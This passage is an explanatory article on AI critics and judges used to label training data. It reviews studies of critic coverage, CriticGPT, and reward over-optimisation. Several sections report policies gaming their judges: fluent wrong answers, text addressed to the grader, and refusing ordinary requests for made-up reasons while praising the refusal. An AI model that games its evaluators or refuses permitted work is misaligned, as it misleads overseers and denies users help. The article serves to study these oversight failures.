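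The comparison also explains why rare criticisms take many samples to find. If a critic produces a particular criticism in 1% of its samples, a developer needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The training method affects how often rare criticisms appear. A model trained to imitate human comments incurs a large penalty if it gives almost no probability to a comment that people wrote, which pushes it to cover all of them. Reinforcement learning that rates comments one at a time pushes the critic to repeat whichever kind of comment most reliably earns a high rating. A developer could instead reward a whole list of comments for the number of distinct, valid flaws it identifies.

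With pass-or-fail labels, a critic needs to make only one serious criticism of each bad answer, so comparing it to an image generator that must cover every kind of image overstates what it has to do. But a critic's gaps can do more harm. An image generator that never draws a rare breed of dog has a fixed and often harmless gap, whereas if a critic never mentions a rare flaw, training on its labels can make that flaw common. A developer can also compare an image generator's output with real pictures the generator has not seen, but the hardest tasks have no corresponding collection of correct criticisms, which makes it difficult to cover every kind of flaw.

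### When the policy can write better answers than the critic can single out

In an appendix they call "highly speculative", Saunders and colleagues raise a similar worry. They imagine a task that people can grade correctly only with the right criticisms. Suppose the model could learn to write very good answers if every label were correct, but can't always explain what is wrong with somewhat worse ones. The judge then has no reason to mark the worse answers down, so training may never bring out the good ones. Continuing to optimise against the criticisms would produce answers that look good to people but aren't.

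Suppose a policy writes both complete proofs and proofs with a subtle gap that the critic can't explain. Both kinds pass, so the labels can't favour the complete proofs, even though the policy could have learned to write them reliably.

To avoid this, Saunders and colleagues recommend training the critic until its criticisms pick out good answers at least as well as the policy can write them. This target is sensible, but it compares average abilities, so a critic could meet it and still miss one kind of flaw completely. Their more ambitious goal is a model that can explain to people why every poor answer is poor. The model wouldn't have to explain everything it knows to do this, because one serious flaw can be enough to show that an answer is poor.

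The same paper uses an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to argue that criticism is a natural kind of help. The analogy treats a person as a computer that can do only a limited amount of work and a model as one with no limit. If the model learns by copying people, it can solve only problems that people can solve themselves. If people check its answers, it can also solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Criticism extends this to problems that ask whether there is an answer with no recognisable critique. In symbols, with V(a, c) meaning that a person accepts criticism c of answer a, the condition is:

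∃a ∀c ¬V(a, c)

This means that there is an answer a such that, for every possible criticism c, a person does not accept c. Finding a good chess move has the same form, because a move is good if no reply refutes it. One refutation is enough to reject a move, but showing that a move is good requires ruling out every reply. Even a weak player can follow a refutation once someone demonstrates it.

DaemonicSigil's requirement is in the words "for every possible criticism". The analogy satisfies it by assuming a critic with unlimited computing power, which finds any acceptable criticism that exists. A real critic samples a handful of comments, so the lack of an objection shows only that it didn't find one. The condition also covers only recognisable criticisms, so an answer with a serious flaw fully meets it if nobody could recognise a description of the flaw.

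Some flaws may be of this kind. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance without being able to say how. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could similarly judge answers by statistical patterns that are often right but hard to justify. For example, a model grading summaries might recognise the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, and expect mistakes without having found one. In an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning reaches a false conclusion, but nobody can locate the faulty step. Critics cannot help with such answers under any labelling rule, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't address them. A developer could use the model's unexplained verdict as the label instead, but then a person would have no stated reason to check.

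## Do critics report the flaws they are able to detect?

A critic can leave a flaw out of its comments because it doesn't recognise the flaw. It can also be able to tell that an answer is bad, yet write nothing that would show a judge why. Either failure lets flawed answers pass. Fixing the first requires a more capable critic, while fixing the second may only require different training or instructions.

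Saunders and colleagues tried to separate the two failures in 2022, using models far weaker than today's.

### Planted flaws in summaries

Their main task was to read a passage and summarise the part about a given topic. In one example, the question was where a story about a quiet king is set, and the summary described a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that the summary should have mentioned that the story is set in a video game.

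The researchers trained language models of five sizes to imitate people doing this task and several related ones. Each model learned to write and criticise summaries, and to judge whether a summary contained a flaw and whether a criticism was valid. Because one model did all these jobs, the researchers expected it to be able to detect as a critic any mistake it could detect as a writer.

Graders then listed as many flaws as they could find in summaries of longer passages, roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words each. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms from the best model, minus duplicates, each with the model's estimate of how helpful the criticism was. Graders who saw the criticisms could copy one into their list with a click and then edit it, but they edited only about 15% of the ones they used.

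Graders working alone found at least one flaw in 54% of summaries written by the model, and those with the critic's help found one in 78%. The average rating was also lower with the critic's help, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6. These numbers don't prove that the graders became more accurate, since a critic's mistakes could also lead people to see flaws that aren't there. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and to record what the flaw was. Graders found the recorded flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critic. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

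Even with the critic's help, graders missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had no time limit and were told to work long enough to find every flaw in at least 90% of cases. The people who wrote the misleading summaries resemble a policy that has learned what graders overlook, and a policy producing flaws like theirs would have got most of them past the grader and critic together. Most of the extra flaws that graders found with the critic's help were minor, although the number of serious flaws they found also rose.

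The 45% is the result for a person and a critic working together. It doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the other flaws or recognised them and didn't mention them.

### One scale for writing, judging and criticising

To find out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: generating answers, discriminating between good and bad answers, and criticising them. These abilities don't naturally come in the same units. The researchers therefore used each one to produce an answer, and measured how good the resulting answers were:

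- For generation, they took a single answer from the model.
- For discrimination, they took two answers and kept the one that the model considered less likely to contain a flaw.
- For criticism, they took two answers, had the model criticise each, and kept the answer with the less severe criticism. A person judged the severity, and an invalid criticism counted as the least severe.

In an invented example, half of a model's answers are good. If two answers are drawn at random, both are good 25% of the time, both are bad 25% of the time, and only one is good 50% of the time. The choice between them matters only when one is good and the other is bad, so even a perfect chooser raises the chance of getting a good answer only from 50% to 75%.

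Suppose the model's own verdict picks the good answer in 80% of mixed pairs, which contain one good answer and one bad one. Choosing by that verdict gives a good answer 65% of the time (25% from pairs where both answers are good, plus half of 80%). Suppose also that the critic names a real flaw in the bad answer in 40% of mixed pairs, and a coin toss settles the rest. Choosing by critique then picks the good answer in 70% of mixed pairs and gives a good answer 60% of the time. The discriminator-critique gap, the difference between a model's ability to tell that an answer is flawed and its ability to state the flaw, is 5 percentage points.

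The gap for summarisation was positive, meaning that the model's verdicts contained information about the quality of its summaries that its criticisms left out. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But the gap stayed about the same at every size, so Saunders and colleagues had no evidence that making models larger would close it.

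They also tested artificial tasks where a program could check every answer and criticism. The gap was positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. It was negative for addition and for RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts. It was also negative for alphabetizing words, a task covered in an appendix.

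Saunders and colleagues attribute a negative gap, where a model seems able to state flaws it can't detect, mainly to how they measured criticism, which gives the critic help that the discriminator doesn't get. Suppose a model is unsure whether a sum is right but has to criticise it anyway, and guesses that the sixth digit should be a 4. If the guess is correct, the checking program confirms it and the sum loses to its rival. If the guess is wrong, the program rejects it and it doesn't count against the sum. The critic can therefore make claims it has little confidence in, whereas nothing corrects the discriminator's verdict before it counts.

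The researchers suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model had to judge the validity of its own criticisms, but they didn't test this. They also noted that writing out a criticism may help a model find a flaw, as working through a problem on paper helps a person. A real judge who can reliably recognise false objections gives the critic the same freedom to guess as the outside check does, though few judges are as reliable as a program that has the correct sum.

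Part of the positive gap for summaries came from asking for too few criticisms. Each answer received only one, and the choices improved when a person saw eight, though they still seemed to fall short of the model's direct verdicts. People also supplied the ground truth for summaries, and the experiment with planted flaws had shown that people miss many flaws. A good verdict also doesn't prove that the model has found a flaw it could describe, since the verdict may rest on a clue such as the writer's style.

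### Testing criticism as a training signal

Best-of-2 is a weak test of a critic, since a flawed answer has to beat only one rival. Saunders and colleagues therefore also used the criticisms to choose among four and eight summaries. Best-of-4 gave consistently better results than best-of-2, but best-of-8 may have been worse than best-of-4, though the measurements were noisy. If the drop is real, choosing among eight summaries favoured ones that avoided criticism without being better, which is over-optimisation after only eight samples. A person was still judging the criticisms in this test. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their critics were not robust at telling good answers from bad.

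Another experiment left out the person and used a simple two-step debate, in which one model answers and another criticises. The researchers paired honest summaries with the deliberately misleading ones and measured how often each of two scores identified the honest one. One score was the model's direct estimate of how likely a summary was to contain a flaw. For the other, the model wrote several criticisms of the summary, estimated how helpful each was, and used the highest estimate as the score against the summary.

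The criticism score became more accurate as the model wrote more criticisms, but it never matched the direct estimate and seemed to be levelling off below it. For this task, a developer who wanted automatic labels would have got more accurate ones by asking the model whether the summary was flawed than by asking it for criticisms and grading those.

Saunders and colleagues gave several reasons not to generalise from this result. Their helpfulness estimate may have favoured trivial but undeniable complaints, and they had no model that estimated severity. People's mistakes in labelling the summaries may have been mostly careless ones, which average out over enough training data, and criticism might have a larger advantage on tasks where people are consistently wrong. Larger models might also do better.

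### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique programs instead of summaries. The earlier critics learned by imitating comments that people had written, while CriticGPT learned through RLHF from people's ratings of its comments.

To help raters notice what a critic had left out, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also gave the contractors a critic to test their bugs on and asked them to make sure it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The contractor who inserted a bug then ranked their own description of it alongside three model-written criticisms of the program. Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse.

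Longer criticisms caught more bugs but made more false objections, a trade-off that McAleese and colleagues controlled with a search method. It makes the critic start by quoting a passage of the program, so that it has to comment on something. The method samples four continuations, keeps the two that the critic's reward model scores highest, and makes the critic quote another passage. After four rounds it has 28 candidate criticisms, and it picks the one with the highest value of:

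reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

As a made-up example, a criticism that quotes two passages might score 1.0 and one that quotes five might score 0.7. With no length bonus, the shorter criticism wins. With a bonus of 0.2 per passage, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so the longer one wins. Raising the bonus therefore increases both coverage and false objections, without retraining the critic. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels, because it was too expensive to collect labels and train a separate policy for each one.

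Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. Raters preferred the models' criticisms to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search method.

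The natural bugs were mistakes that ChatGPT had made in real tasks and that a contractor had already caught, so the test could not include bugs that nobody had noticed. The natural bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to find.

The most widely quoted result for natural bugs is a preference rate of 63%, but the sources describe it differently. In their abstract, McAleese and colleagues report that raters preferred model-written criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing the work, reports that raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. Both are correct, since the paper's appendix lists 62.8% for CriticGPT against people and 62.7% for CriticGPT against ChatGPT.

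Neither comparison measures coverage, because a rater can prefer a criticism for being shorter or more accurate. OpenAI attributes CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT partly to fewer trivial complaints and fewer imaginary problems. OpenAI's claim at the start of the post that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform" those without it 60% of the time is also based on raters' preferences. Raters chose the criticisms from people using CriticGPT over those from people working alone in 60.4% of comparisons.

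People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete criticisms than people working alone. They made fewer false objections than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than people working alone.

### What CriticGPT left out

McAleese and colleagues found that, without the search method, CriticGPT had learned from its training on inserted bugs to omit many types of error that were rare among them. Its comments on natural bugs could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT. This may be partly because ChatGPT had received more training, since CriticGPT did better than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount. The search method restored much of the missing coverage.

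McAleese and colleagues also looked for a discriminator-critique gap. They trained separate models, called discriminators, to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program, and examined the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these cases, so a model can describe flaws that a similar model fails to detect. The researchers concluded that training discriminators was not good enough for finding out what a model knows, and left measuring the gap to future work.

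Critics did not significantly help people with hard competition problems. Contractors had twenty minutes to choose which of two programs passed all the tests, without running either. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic wrote only one criticism of each program. The researchers suspected that this difference in effort explained the result, but they didn't test whether a critic with more computation would do better. Training creates a similar imbalance, because a policy may write thousands of answers before the labels favour the ones that pass the critic.

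Results were better for labels that people had already given. CriticGPT reviewed many answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the criticism at hand. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without criticisms, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is inexact because the critic had selected the answers in which it reported problems, but it suggests that criticism can correct many labels that people get wrong.

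McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on labels made with CriticGPT's help. They said the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without such help but was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also explained why that might be false. A critic can remove some human biases from the labels while adding new ones, and if the new biases are consistent, they could make training worse, as systematic misses do under the pass-rate rule.

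### What newer models report

The results from 2022 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because current models are much better at finding mistakes. Measuring the improvement requires checking what a critic wrote as well as its verdict, because a critic can rightly call a solution wrong while blaming a correct step. *RealCritic* (2025) faults an earlier test, CriticBench, for treating every criticism with a correct verdict as a good one.

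*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured verdicts and explanations separately. The researchers assembled collections of long solutions to difficult problems, with experts' notes on the errors. They asked eight models released in 2024 and 2025 to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, to name the error. The table gives the best model's result on five of the collections. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model rejects correct solutions or accepts flawed ones.

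| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Errors correctly named | Comparison for naming errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.937 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.799 | 69.1% | 78.5% (a model that also saw the correct solution) |
| Questions applying theorems | 0.872 | 87.4% | 90.5% (a model that also saw the correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.970 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
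| Arguments with the right conclusion but wrong reasons | not tested | 40.1% | 26.4% (human experts) |

F1 and the share of errors named are different kinds of score, so subtracting one column from the other would not give a discriminator-critique gap. Comparing models is more informative. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the errors. A developer who chose a critic by its verdicts alone could therefore pick one that explains them poorly.

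Some failures to name an error probably reflect disagreement about how to describe it. A Claude model decided whether each description matched the expert's, and even a model that could see the correct solution to a science problem agreed with the expert about the first error only 78.5% of the time. Without the solution, the best model agreed 69.1% of the time, so the models also missed errors that they could find with more information.

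The last row of the table matters most for a judge that reads criticisms. Recchia and colleagues gave the models arguments that rightly called a program correct or incorrect, but for faulty reasons. The best model identified the fault only 40.1% of the time. When the researchers reviewed the failures, they found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in an argument when the conclusion was right. The human experts also agreed less on this task, so ambiguous cases may explain part of the low score.

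Critics report an even smaller share of the flaws in long documents. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used language models to insert errors into papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and the process produced 713 paper-error pairs. They then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT 5 did best, including the right passage 19.2% of the time with three guesses and 39.1% with ten. To get the higher figure, a reviewer would have to check ten passages in every paper, most of them without the planted error. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less from the extra guesses, rising from 15.7% to 19.8%.

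Instructions can also determine whether a critic reports the flaws it can find. Xi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find errors in papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked to look for errors. The model was the same in both cases, so it must not have used all of its ability in the general review.

AI systems built for reviewing can report more of a paper's flaws than human reviewers do. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI and human peer reviewers. The most thorough AI system reported 64.4% of the critical flaws and 47.0% of the minor ones, while the human reviewers reported 31.1% and 25.3%. About 3.6% of the flaws the system reported were imaginary, and none of these was critical. This result doesn't contradict the one from Xi and colleagues, who inserted errors they intended to be challenging. In both tests, the best system missed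 more than a third of the serious problems.

In both of those tests, the model is asked for flaws. *RPCBench* (2026) covers requests for recommendations that rest on a false premise, which the model has to point out unprompted. On average, 11 models detected the false premise about 52% of the time. When they did, most could usually locate it and choose a sensible response. This suggests that the main obstacle is detecting the false premise rather than explaining it. However, it is hard to be certain from the replies, because a model that detects a false premise and goes along with it responds much like one that never detected it.

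A critic may also have more trouble with answers from a model like itself. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in reasoning about sound recordings. Only two of the models judged their own reasoning more accurately than other models' reasoning, and some of the strongest critics were substantially less accurate on their own reasoning. A model that misunderstands a recording when it answers may misunderstand it again when it checks the answer. These were mostly small audio models, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a large critic of code or essays.

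OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as the system whose code it checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in model-written code, at every level of computation they tested. They suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check, but shared blind spots would produce the same pattern.

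## What happens when a model is trained against an AI critic or judge?

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which a model judge grades the policy's answers without reading criticisms. The mechanism should be the same with a critic, because the policy still learns only from the label, but the size of the effect may differ. A good critic can point out flaws the judge would have missed, so fewer bad answers pass. But criticisms also introduce new errors, because the judge may believe a false objection or take a lack of criticism as a sign that an answer is sound.

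### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues also described over-optimisation mathematically. They trained a small reward model on preference labels from a larger one, then optimised a policy against the small model. They treated the larger model's score, the "gold" score, as true quality.

They needed a measure of how far this had moved the policy from its starting point, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For any answer that the new policy writes, one can divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the original one. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the original seldom wrote. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, and found that the gold score, R, followed these formulas:

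- Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the original policy. The researchers fitted the constants α and β to their data, and the values depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α gives a bigger gain at first, and with a larger β the reward model's errors cancel the gain sooner.

The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, where R is α²/4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this peak comes at an N of about 1,400. A developer who sampled more answers than that would get worse ones, even though the smaller reward model would score them higher. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. Its formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that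 it holds for very small changes to the policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold score for N up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The constants still have to be measured for each case. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how these constants depend on the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model, which matters because a developer with few comparisons should presumably stop optimising earlier.

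Reward models were harder to exploit when they were larger or trained on more data. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the original model for both, and the smaller reward model overrated both by almost the same amount. Penalising the policy for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

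They also worked out what would happen if the reward model's only fault were random noise, added to the gold score independently of the answer. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about the noise, the gold score would still rise whenever the reward model's score did, only by less, so this noise can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. The fall is easier to explain if the reward model consistently scores some kinds of answer too high, which is also why a critic's blind spot is dangerous.

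### Judges that reason before grading

Unlike a reward model, many current judges write out their reasoning before they grade, making them more like a critic and judge combined. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes them safer to train against.

Their experiment has the same structure as the one by Gao and colleagues. A strong reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge and graded answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same grades. Some of these judges gave a grade immediately, while others also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies on the smaller judges' grades for up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new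 requests.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies reached the top grade of 9 from the judge that trained them. The reference judge's grades for the same answers eventually fell, and every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end. Larger non-reasoning judges let the reference judge's grades peak higher and delayed the reward hacking, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either.

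Policies trained with reasoning judges also reached almost the highest possible reward, but this time the reference judge's grades rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The late rise came from a strategy that fooled the judge, not from better answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests for made-up reasons and added text meant to influence the grader, including praise for its own refusal. The reference judge gave these answers high grades, and it still failed to detect the problem after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this strategy.

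GPT-4.1, a different judge, made the same mistake on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test that compares pairs of answers. It preferred this policy's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. The policies based on two Qwen models scored much lower on this test, so whether a policy learns such a strategy depends on the policy as well as the judge.

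Any experiment that uses a stronger model as the reference has this weakness. Gao and colleagues avoided it by defining the gold score as true quality, which works for studying over-optimisation but can't reveal the gold model's own errors. If Liu and colleagues had looked only at the reference judge's grades, they would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The judges' accuracy before training did little to predict these outcomes. The largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge, and training against it led to ordinary reward hacking. A much smaller reasoning judge scored 85.9, and training against it produced the policy that fooled the reference judge. A third judge, the same size as the second, also reasoned but had not learned from the reference judge's reasoning. It scored 85.1, and the policies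 trained against it again showed ordinary reward hacking. Giving the non-reasoning judge a rubric written by the reference judge for each request raised its score to 89.7 but did not stop the reward hacking.

One possible explanation is that a judge learning to reason like the reference judge also learns its blind spots, so a policy that exploits one judge will exploit the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was not used in the training.

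### Pass rates that rise while accuracy stays flat

Tasks with known answers don't need a reference judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model both write and judge answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge saw the question and the proposed answer but not the correct one. The model then trained on pairs of answers, one that the judge had passed and one that it had failed.

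After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of answers to the test questions, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Accuracy was low because Zhou deliberately stopped the policy from reasoning before it answered.

The judge was the same model as the policy, so it might have become more lenient during training. Zhou checked this by giving the answers to a copy of the model from before training. On a smaller set of questions, this unchanged judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the first round and 89% of those from the next, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. When Zhou repeated the training with rewards for correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's overrating didn't grow and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

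Simple arithmetic limits how far a judge can overrate a policy. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that pass, and m the share of correct answers that fail. Then:

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the amount by which the pass rate exceeds the accuracy:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Both f and m lie between zero and one, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. A judge can overrate a policy that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. This limit follows from the definitions, so the experiments can only show how close training brings the gap to it. In the main experiment, the gap reached 73.5 points out of a possible 79.1. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was 8.6 points out of a possible 16.4. On TruthfulQA, a set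 of factual questions that the policy mostly answered correctly, the judge slightly underrated it. The pass-rate rule also implies that blind spots matter most where correct answers are rare.

Other judges had the same weakness. Zhou showed the wrong answers to models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and counted an answer as passing only if all three accepted it. This panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. When the panel itself supplied the reward, its acceptance rate for the policy's wrong answers rose more, from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a larger judge that had taken no part in the training rose from 56% to 85%. Adding judges helps catch mistakes only if they fail on different answers, and choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that.

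Zhou's judge could have caught nearly all these errors, since it solved 93% of the problems when working alone. But even when instructed to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%. Zhou then hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem, and used the resulting verdict as the training reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs. The policy didn't become more accurate, but the training no longer taught it to write convincing mistakes.

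This remedy works only if the judge can do the task itself and the answers can be compared exactly, so it helps little with long essays or with problems too hard for the judge. In a test on programming problems, Zhou let judges choose among 16 programs. When a larger judge committed to its own solution first, it overrated the chosen programs by 23 points instead of 38. With the same step, a small judge's overrating rose from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

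Chance also affects the outcome. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with a Gemma model, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, but not in the other two.

### How much a stronger judge helps

Less capable judges usually do worse. This may be because of their own limited ability or because of the gap in ability between judge and policy. If the gap is what matters, developers would have to improve their judges as fast as their policies to keep the judges as effective as they are now. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a problem that "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

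Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by training two small policies against several judges, in 12 pairings. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion. Each judge read a GSM8K problem and a solution and answered yes or no, without reasoning first. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured yes.

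Wang measured how deeply a policy had fooled its judge with the "fooled fraction":

h = (f − f₀) ÷ (1 − f₀)

Here f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts now, and f₀ is the share it accepted before training. A value of 0 means the judge is no worse than it was, and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the results for the smaller policy after about 150 training steps. That policy got 33% of the test problems right before training.

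| Judge | Share of test answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

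Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Size was a poor guide across families, since the fooled fraction for judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. The judge's reliability at scoring correct answers above wrong ones before training was a better guide. Its correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.69 across the 12 pairings, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. The wrong solutions were usually ordinary and fluently written, with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip.

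It is less clear whether the gap in ability between judge and policy determined how soon the policy fooled the judge. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the smaller policy faced a 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy faced a 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the greater advantage over its policy, so it should have lasted at least as long if the gap determined the timing, but it was fooled about 3.5 times sooner. The other planned comparison had a similar result, but Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to answer the question. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the judge is clearly weaker than the model it supervises.

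None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy on the test problems by more than 4 percentage points on average. To test whether the judges' labels caused this, Wang repeated the training with rewards for correct answers instead. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so the labels do seem to explain its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy improved by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the short training may explain its lack of progress as much as the judges do. But short training wouldn't explain why its accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges.

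Wang's results also qualify Zhou's finding that judges share blind spots. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent. Perhaps mistakes that fool a better judge are also harder for other judges to detect. The study is small, with two to four runs for each pairing. An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

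Kenton and colleagues tested a weaker judge supervising a stronger policy on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when they prevented the judge from reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. This fits both explanations, because these restrictions reduced the judge's ability and so widened the gap between it and the policy.

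### Which weakness a policy exploits first

A judge may have many blind spots, and a policy doesn't exploit them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a simple way to predict which comes first. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of answers with that pattern that earn a reward in one training step, on average, when training starts:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

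A pattern's exposure is the share of answers that contain it times its pass rate, as in the pass-rate rule, times the number of answers in a batch. As an invented example, say a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 4% of them contain a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the exposure is about 6.1. If 1% contain a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, it is about 2.3. The judge is worse at rejecting the second pattern, but the first earns more rewards at the start because the policy writes it more often.

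Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using seven different judges. The judges' task was easier than in the other experiments, because they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 patterns that others had found to fool such judges. All were answers with no real mathematics in them, such as bare claims of correctness or text addressed to the grader.

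The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge wrongly accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often in only 2. Patterns took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded answers, so a pattern with twice the exposure took hold in about half the time. Before ten further runs, the researchers recorded which pattern they expected the policy to exploit first, and they were right in nine.

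Exposure predicts only which pattern appears first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often appeared later, and in some of those runs it replaced the first one, as the pass-rate rule predicts.

#### Why hard problems are more dangerous

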